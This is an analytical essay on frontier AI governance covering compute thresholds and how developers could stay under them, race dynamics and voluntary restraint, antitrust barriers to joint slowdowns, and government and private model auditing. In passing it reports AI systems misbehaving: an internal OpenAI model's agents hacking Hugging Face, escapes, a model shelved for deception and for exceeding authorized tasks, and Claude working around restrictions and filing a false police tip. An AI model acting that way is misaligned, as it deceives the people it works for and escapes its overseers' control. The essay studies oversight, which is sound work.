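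One way to make a model more capable without more training compute is to let it reason for longer when someone uses it. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Epoch AI thinks its training probably took less than 10^25 operations, which would put it below both the EU's and California's thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a task requiring a 10^26 model in a single attempt might require only a 10^24 model that can make many attempts. Suppose a small model finds a way into a computer system in 5 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent. The attacker can tell when an attempt has worked and ignore the rest.

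None of the compute thresholds that Ansari compares includes these run-time operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* concludes that regulators would have to interpret the EU's phrase about compute "used for" training quite broadly for it to cover reasoning models.

California and the EU both include reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, in their totals, but it can add much more ability than pretraining with the same number of operations. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's because, at the time, further reinforcement learning was a better use of OpenAI's computers than more pretraining. More efficient designs also increase the ability gained per operation. Kimi says that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2. If that holds at larger sizes, a developer could use 4 × 10^25 operations,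 well below California's threshold, to get the ability that once took 10^26.

Distillation lets a developer avoid the thresholds more directly, by training a small model on a large one's answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this often works better than using reinforcement learning on the small model itself. If a large model with 1 trillion active parameters writes 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, the writing takes about 2 × 10^23 operations, at roughly two per parameter for each token. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens that include those solutions takes another 6 × 10^24. The two steps total 6.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold even if training the large model took 10^27.

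*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the EU counts the compute used to produce synthetic data (text written by a model for use in training). But in this example, that is only about 3 percent of the total. Most of the compute went into training the large model, which the Act's wording does not clearly include.

Continual updates make it hard to decide when to stop counting operations toward a threshold. If models learn from everyday use and every operation counts, heavy use alone will eventually push a chatbot past any threshold. But if nothing after release counts, a developer can release a model just below the threshold and keep training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a developer should count repeated steps twice when a training run fails and restarts. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might count as a frontier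 model in one state but not in another.

This matters less for the largest training runs, which have kept growing. Epoch AI's public data put the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026, probably including Claude Mythos 5. That is one outsider's estimate, but even if it is five times too high, those models are above both thresholds. Compute still identifies the leading developers reliably, but it is much less reliable for companies just behind them, which can learn from the leaders' models and methods.

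### The case for a cheap first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) calls a threshold an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) argues that compute suits this purpose because it correlates with ability and is easier to quantify than the other inputs to AI development. A developer can also calculate it before training, when there is no model to test yet.

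How accurate a threshold has to be depends on what it triggers. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them exceed the threshold and 5 of those 20 are dangerous. If exceeding the threshold leads only to a round of tests, the developers of the 15 models caught by mistake lose a little time and money. If it leads to a six-month wait for a license, they lose much more. Compute thresholds therefore work better for disclosure and testing rules than for licensing.

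A dangerous model among the other 980 would get no attention, and better tests of the 20 would not find it. The EU's power to designate smaller models is a sensible precaution, provided someone tells the Commission which ones to examine.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability trigger, which might seem simpler, would regulate any model that can help make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, whatever its size. It would cover the small fine-tuning firm if its model were dangerous, and would leave out a huge model with no dangerous capabilities.

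But such a trigger discourages developers from testing their models. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a test will reveal a dangerous ability, and that a positive result would cost it $50 million in delays and safeguards. Running the test then has an expected cost of $10 million, plus the testers' fees. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public depends on the largest developers for most of what it knows about AI's dangers.

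They also think lawmakers don't yet know enough to define the most dangerous abilities. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether models that deceive their developers in experiments would do so in ordinary use. Dangerous abilities may also appear partway through training, when they are hardest to measure, so a developer might not know whether the law applied to it until the risky part of training was over.

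Combining the two kinds of trigger solves much of the incentive problem. A compute or spending threshold could decide who must test, and the results could decide what safeguards they need. Developers would then have to test whatever they expected to find. Having the government run the test, as the June executive order does with the NSA's classified test of hacking ability, also makes unfavorable results harder to avoid. But if the standard is secret, developers cannot work out in advance whether a model will exceed it.

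### Open weights, internal models and inference providers

Releasing a model's weights counts as deployment under SB 53, which defines the term to include letting others copy or modify the model. The law therefore covers open-weight developers in the same way as closed ones if their training runs are large enough. But someone who later fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards will usually be far below every threshold in the table.

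Requiring a safety framework from every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model would make little sense. Lawmakers could instead ask the original developer to test, before releasing the weights, how easily others can remove the safeguards. A rule that applied after release would be much less useful because the developer cannot take the weights back.

Rules that exempt models behind the frontier would also contain dangerous capabilities only briefly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for hacking tasks was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold in January, an open model with similar skills could be available by August, and it may have taken less compute to train.

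Laws that focus on products are harder to apply to models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 covers these models fairly well because its definition of a developer depends on starting a training run, and large developers must report on the risks of internal use. But companies don't have to publish a report on a new model until they give outsiders access to it.

It is less settled whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may. The Hugging Face hack made the question urgent, since OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the hack. A rule triggered by release would miss such a model, however low its compute threshold.

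Inference providers run models for customers and may not have trained any themselves, but they supply run-time computing that training thresholds don't count. Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to check their customers' identities and keep records. Checking is fairly easy when a customer rents 10,000 chips for three months to train a model, but much harder when software sends millions of small requests. Monitoring those requests would also intrude more on privacy, and a determined customer could divide the work among several providers or run an open model on its own computers.

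A trigger for these companies could depend on how much computing a single customer buys. It would miss some people, but it could flag someone running a modest model at enormous scale, which no training threshold would do.

### Who should update the threshold

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier training runs grows about fivefold each year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be 1/125 of the largest run three years later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 165 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. With fixed thresholds, regulators could spend most of their time on models that are no longer unusual.

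The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had asked for one (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

California's legislature decides whether to change the state's thresholds. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favor thresholds based on compute and revenue over ones based on capability. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the threshold directly.

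A private standards body, such as the one Demis Hassabis proposed, could probably move faster than either. But its members would decide which of their competitors had to follow the rules, so a public agency should at least have to approve the threshold.

The legislature could instead define the threshold relative to the frontier, for example as a tenth of the largest training run so far. In Epoch AI's middle projection, about 11 notable models are above that threshold in 2030, few enough for an agency to examine closely. The legislature could write the formula into law, and an agency could publish the resulting number each January so that developers could plan. The agency would need confidential figures from every leading developer to calculate the number.

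A relative threshold has a more serious flaw, because a model does not become safe when someone builds a larger one. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, a similar model will still be able to do so in 2030, when many more companies can afford to train one. An agency should therefore test some of the models it would exempt before it raises the threshold.

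## Whether companies restrain themselves without compulsion

A legal threshold matters less if developers would hold back dangerous models without one. Some people expect them to, because a careless developer can lose customers, employees and lawsuits. Others expect competition to outweigh those pressures whenever a rival is close behind.

### How a race starts

Dario Amodei makes both arguments. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives." In the November sequel, he still defended his "Race to the Top," in which recruits, and sometimes customers and the media, reward good safety practices.

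An example shows how careful companies can end up racing. Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model and can either release it now or spend three months on safety work. The numbers are invented and represent what each outcome is worth to each company, after subtracting what it would have to pay for accidents.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
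| A releases early | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Both companies do best if both wait. If A expects B to wait, A should wait too, since it gets 10 by waiting and 7 by releasing early. But if A expects B to release early, A should do the same and get 4 instead of 0. So A may release early because it doubts that B will wait, even if A isn't reckless.

If p is the probability that B waits, waiting is worth 10p to A, and releasing early is worth 7p + 4(1 − p). Waiting is better only when p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. That threshold is harder to reach with more competitors. If A has five rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of waiting, the chance that all five wait is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. At 85 percent each, it falls to 44 percent. If an early release by any one rival hurts A as much as it does in the table, A could trust every rival a great deal and still decide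 to release early.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harsher game than the one in the table. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would release early even if it were certain that B would wait. The table would show a prisoner's dilemma if beating a cautious rival to market were worth 12 instead of 7. Reliable information about B can solve the problem in the table, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to penalize early release. A penalty of 5 would be enough, because A would then do better by waiting whatever B did. In principle, angry customers, departing staff and lawsuits could add up to that penalty without any new law. The disagreement is therefore largely about how large these penalties are compared with the gain from being first.

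Many employees doubt that the incentives for restraint are strong enough. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. Staff are central to the argument that concern for reputation restrains companies, because a few hundred of them have skills that every developer wants. Yet the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development.

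Financial pressure also discourages restraint. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multiyear commitments. A company with commitments that large needs new models to sell. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. Karpf's newsletter of the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

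Amodei also admits that a company has the most influence over its rivals' practices when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes the strategy a bad trade, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race toward superintelligence in return for safety practices he considers far from adequate.

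### Scores for the 2023 promises

The White House commitments of 2023 are a good test of voluntary restraint because they carried no penalties. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. They applied these to the 15 original signatories and Apple, which joined in 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

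The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple got 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41. This pattern gives some support to the argument from reputation, since the best-known developers did best. But some of the promises made little sense for the lower-scoring companies, a few of which barely develop models.

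The scores for individual promises are less encouraging. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was about 17 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government. Companies seem to have kept the promises that helped them sell products more reliably than the ones that only cost money.

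However, a score based on public evidence can be too low. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. A developer with excellent but secret security would get a zero for it. Secrecy is sometimes sensible, because a detailed description of defenses can help a thief.

A score can also be too high. Companies that made no audio or images automatically passed the four watermarking indicators, and without those the average falls from 53 percent to about 47. A point for having a safety program doesn't show that the program works, or that the company started it because it had promised to. OpenAI earned the top score for its conduct up to December 2024, and its agents hacked Hugging Face 19 months later.

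In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. If competition over safety were as strong as Amodei believes, the leaders should have come closer to that figure, because they could read each other's frameworks. But most of the frameworks were less than two years old, and some companies have rewritten theirs since.

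### Promises that companies weakened

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Outsiders could not check how much computing power the team was getting, so the company's reputation suffered only after the promise had failed.

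Other changes were responses to competition. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026 for a similar reason. Both companies were in effect saying that their actions depend on what they think their rivals are doing. They deserve credit for saying so openly, but a promise gives little protection in a race if it lapses when a rival neglects safety.

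### What the delays of 2026 cost

Developers also took some expensive precautions in 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

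OpenAI gave up several weeks of sales though no law required it to. But it did so two months after the Hugging Face hack, while state officials were demanding answers. It also had commercial reasons to wait, since customers would dislike a model that deceived them and did things they hadn't asked for. The decision shows that internal tests can stop a release, but not that OpenAI would hold back a model that worked well for its customers and endangered everyone else.

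Anthropic's delay had less to do with the product. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was a lot in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it risked about half its lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment and other safety work.

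The effect on the pace of AI may be much smaller than the cost to Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods to use in January. The estimate, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low, measures only time. The delay will still have been useful if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

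Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days at first. The difference of 46 to 76 days roughly measures how much longer he thinks developers should wait than Anthropic is willing to try alone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote of Anthropic's offer, "The inadequacy of this offer very nearly makes me speechless."

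Forecasts suggest that the gap matters. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Either wait has a limited effect because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. A stronger measure would cap the share of computing power that developers may spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. All these figures come from one group's models of something that has never happened, so the ranking of the measures is more believable than the length of the delays.

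Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. This is only one morning's trading, so it is weak evidence against the claim by Rosenbacke and colleagues that capital "will not let the companies slow down." Investors might react differently if a rival used the six weeks to take Anthropic's customers.

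Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune after an earlier round of slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions." In the payoff table, a surprise delay by A does little to change what B expects A to do next time. Hadfield and Freedman warn that self-regulation can also reduce political support for binding rules by making companies look accountable when they aren't.

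### Why slowing down together may need the government

AI companies could end the race by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement might violate the Sherman Act. This is the main US antitrust law, and it forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic could delay its own training run because it acted alone. If it had agreed with OpenAI that both would wait, their customers could have accused them of conspiring to sell worse products. Antitrust law leaves each company free to slow down alone, but doing so may achieve little.

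Four consumers made that accusation on September 18, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They want a court order and triple damages, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. If a court found that 40 million subscribers had each lost $25, tripling would raise the damages from $1 billion to $3 billion.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei wrote in a September essay that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as evidence that they meant to. They still have to prove an agreement, which executives' praise for each other's essays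 does not necessarily establish. Even so, the suit gives companies a reason not to publicly ask the government for permission.

A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Defending an agreement to slow down on the grounds that competition makes AI unsafe seems similar. An agreement to share test methods or security warnings would be much easier to defend, because the companies could still compete on their products.

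Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law needs to change. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks it might prevent a coordinated pause even if outsiders verified it. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate work on security risks. Most experts asked about joint slowdowns for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

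Their caution is understandable, because an exemption broad enough to cover a slowdown might also let the largest developers protect themselves from smaller ones. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

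Companies can learn from guidance what the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would challenge, but guidance does not bind judges or stop consumers from suing. It would probably be enough for sharing safety research. For a slowdown, a law that sets the pace would be safer, because companies that obey the same federal rule have not made a private deal. Such a law would also remove much of the suspicion about an exemption, since a public body would choose the limit.

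On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on AI capability. According to The Next Web, they want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the problem with OpenAI. Besides legal protection, an agreement would need a better measure, because a company that can cheat unnoticed will expect its rivals to cheat too.

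To address cheating, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, which Anthropic has already begun to allow. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can punish the bank. Either could be right, depending on the developers' incentives. If developers prefer to wait whenever their rivals do, as in the payoff table, evaluators could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever its rivals do, so evaluators would mostly just record that developers were racing.

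### What would change each side's mind

It would be evidence against the view that competition overrides voluntary restraint if a developer withheld a profitable model for months because it endangered third parties, while a rival sold an equivalent. Neither autumn delay meets those conditions, since OpenAI's model had faults that customers would notice and Anthropic's next model does not exist yet. Anthropic came closer in April when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but it seems to have been ahead of its rivals at the time. Its current pause on the general release of new frontier models could provide better evidence if competitors release similarly capable models and Anthropic still waits.

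People who trust reputation to restrain companies should reconsider if internal records show that a company failed its own safety standard but went ahead anyway because a rival was about to. Such records rarely become public, but California's case against OpenAI and the consumers' antitrust suit could force companies to hand them over.

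## Whether any overseer can know enough

A lawsuit can reveal what a company knew, but usually long after the harm. To prevent harm, an overseer has to understand a model while its developer can still change it. Supporters of private oversight argue that only private organizations can hire and adapt fast enough to do that. Others reply that only governments have the classified knowledge and legal powers the job requires.

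### Two government institutes

The Trump administration recently renamed CAISI the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its official NIST page. The center leads the US government's unclassified tests of AI models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISI with a much larger budget of £66 million (about $88 million) a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives CAISI's allocation as $10 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because CAISI was also drawing on a two-year federal loan. That fiscal year ended in September, so $10 million is probably closer to CAISI's current funding.

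CAISI's headcount is less clear, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. If the British institute has a little over 100, CAISI has around 30.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in fiscal 2026 | £66 million (about $88 million) |
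| Staff | Probably about 30 | More than 100 |
| Usual pay ceiling | $195,200 (2025) | £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| Models tested | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 systems by December 2025 |
| Time before release | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |

Britain and the US have almost the same pay ceilings, although both governments can pay senior people more. Britain therefore didn't get its larger team by offering higher salaries. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves almost nothing for computing.

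The British institute has the stronger public record. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its staff got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They share such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems. In April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

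CAISI's record is harder to judge. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had evaluated some models that were still unreleased, and that developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. But Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents they published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and don't credit CAISI with finding any.

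Secrecy may explain part of the difference. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. Reports of the change prompted the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials. The restriction may not cover Chinese models, since the AI Security Institute published its joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3 in July.

In these accounts, developers repaired safeguards after a test but did not cancel a release. OpenAI changed its Sol model at the US government's request, though it is unclear whether a CAISI finding was the reason. The results of good tests can also go unused. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the June export-control directive, but Transformer reports that the test results had little apparent influence on the decision.

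### Money and new technology

Dean Ball concedes that both institutes hired well. Transformer names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, among CAISI's staff, and many of the British staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. So skilled people will work for government, at least for a while. Ball's remaining argument is that government is bad at funding this work and slow to adopt new technology.

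Funding is a serious problem in the United States. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. House members tried to authorize more in June, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million, according to Transformer. Britain, by contrast, announced an extra £120 million for its institute in October, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. A government can afford a capable tester if it wants one, but Ball is writing about American institutions, and Congress has not yet paid for one.

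CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. ABC News reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The administration then planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The office has about 30 staff, so it would lose about a tenth of them.

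The evidence on technology is more mixed. IFP reports that the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to Mythos Preview weeks after the model's release. Overseers need such models for their own work. After the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 evaluation transcripts, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 12 working years to read them. But the British institute has built its own software for running tests and tracking what an agent did, and it gives that software away. The institute has avoided much of the slow adoption common in government.

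Thorough testing is also expensive. The British institute found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A test in which an agent tries 100 tasks ten times each would cost $50,000 at $50 an attempt, but $2 million, a fifth of CAISI's yearly allocation, at $2,000 an attempt. An underfunded tester might run the cheaper version and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

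Private evaluators can offer higher salaries than a government agency, but they have no more right to see a model than CAISI does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When developers give evaluators more access, they usually negotiate a separate contract with each one, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. METR has examined some of Anthropic's most advanced models, so private groups can do this work, but it is less clear that they can do it without the developer's permission.

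Public and private testers also work together. Scale, a private company, built a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI has a staff of 30 and should not try to build every test itself.

### Classified knowledge and legal power

Government testers have an advantage when the danger involves state secrets. If a model gives a detailed answer about designing a nuclear weapon, only someone who knows the secret parts of a real design can tell whether the answer would work, and explaining its mistakes to an ordinary tester could reveal those secrets. The AI Security Institute similarly argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators have unique expertise in national security risks. NIST says CAISI's agreements allow it to test models in classified settings.

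But people outside government can hold security clearances too. Contractors already run the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and a licensed private evaluator could also hire cleared staff. In a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan adds that agencies have no practical system for using classified intelligence in model tests. They would first need to arrange clearances and share data with one another. Khan also thinks government lacks the necessary access to models, methods and talent. That goes too far for CAISI, which has some of all three, but it is probably true of most other agencies.

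Legal power is harder for a private group to get. Neither institute has it now, so both depend on developers' cooperation. California's attorney general, who says OpenAI told investigators about the 80 escapes, has no AI laboratory but can issue subpoenas. The same organization doesn't need both expertise and legal power, though, because a public agency could demand a developer's records and hire private specialists to read them.

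### What an assessor has to see

Brundage and colleagues explain that a developer's published documents are not enough, because they rarely give the exact conditions of a test, show whether the results would hold elsewhere, or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. If a developer reports that its model failed every attempt to break into a simulated network, a reader would still need to know how many attempts the model made, how much computing power it could use, and whether customers will get the same version.

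Some redactions are justified, but the developer usually decides what to leave out. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposed audits would check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its redactions were justified. Khan suggests filing a complete, confidential version with a regulator, so that someone outside the company can compare it with the redacted one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

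| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Starting point for all frontier AI; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well as in its models | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
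| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect serious deception by the company | That the company has not misled the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

The access an auditor needs depends on the level of the audit and the question it is meant to answer. It can include a model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few auditors would examine it under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

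An audit must also stay current. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. They want each audit to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. If an auditor approves a model assuming it cannot reach the internet, the approval should end when the company connects it.

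The British institute is hard to place on this scale. The New York Times reports that its researchers don't learn how companies train their leading models, while the institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches." Both could be true if some companies share more than others. The institute has also attacked the internal monitors that companies use to catch misbehaving models, which goes well beyond testing a finished chatbot. This work resembles part of an AAL-2 audit, which would also examine how the company makes decisions.

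### Records of who decided

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to keep a record of each important safety decision, written before anyone acts on it. The record would name who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. It would also say whether the company could still reverse the decision, and someone would later add the outcome. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary that named the person responsible but kept the challengers' names confidential.

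Such a record should cover release decisions and also earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, which can matter more. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. If someone had recorded in May why the traffic seemed unimportant, a supervisor could have asked for more evidence. An auditor who saw only the finished model would not have known to ask about the traffic.

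However, a record helps only when somebody realizes there is a decision to make. If no one notices the traffic, no one will write anything down. A company could also add objections later to make its process look more careful than it was. An assessor therefore also needs the underlying technical logs to check whether the record is complete.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting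 and reporting it "unacceptable." Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Neither government institute would likely have caught this in its usual work. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic had already released in 2025, so it was an unlikely candidate for new tests. A pre-release test would also have missed the conditions in which Anthropic later used the model.

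An annual auditor would have been more likely to find the weakness than the tip. A good auditor would ask whether models could submit forms on live websites, and might have recommended blocking such submissions. But if one of 141,000 transcripts is bad, an auditor who reads a random sample of 1,410 has only a 1 percent chance of finding it. Even if 20 are bad, the chance of finding at least one is about 18 percent (1 − 0.99^20).

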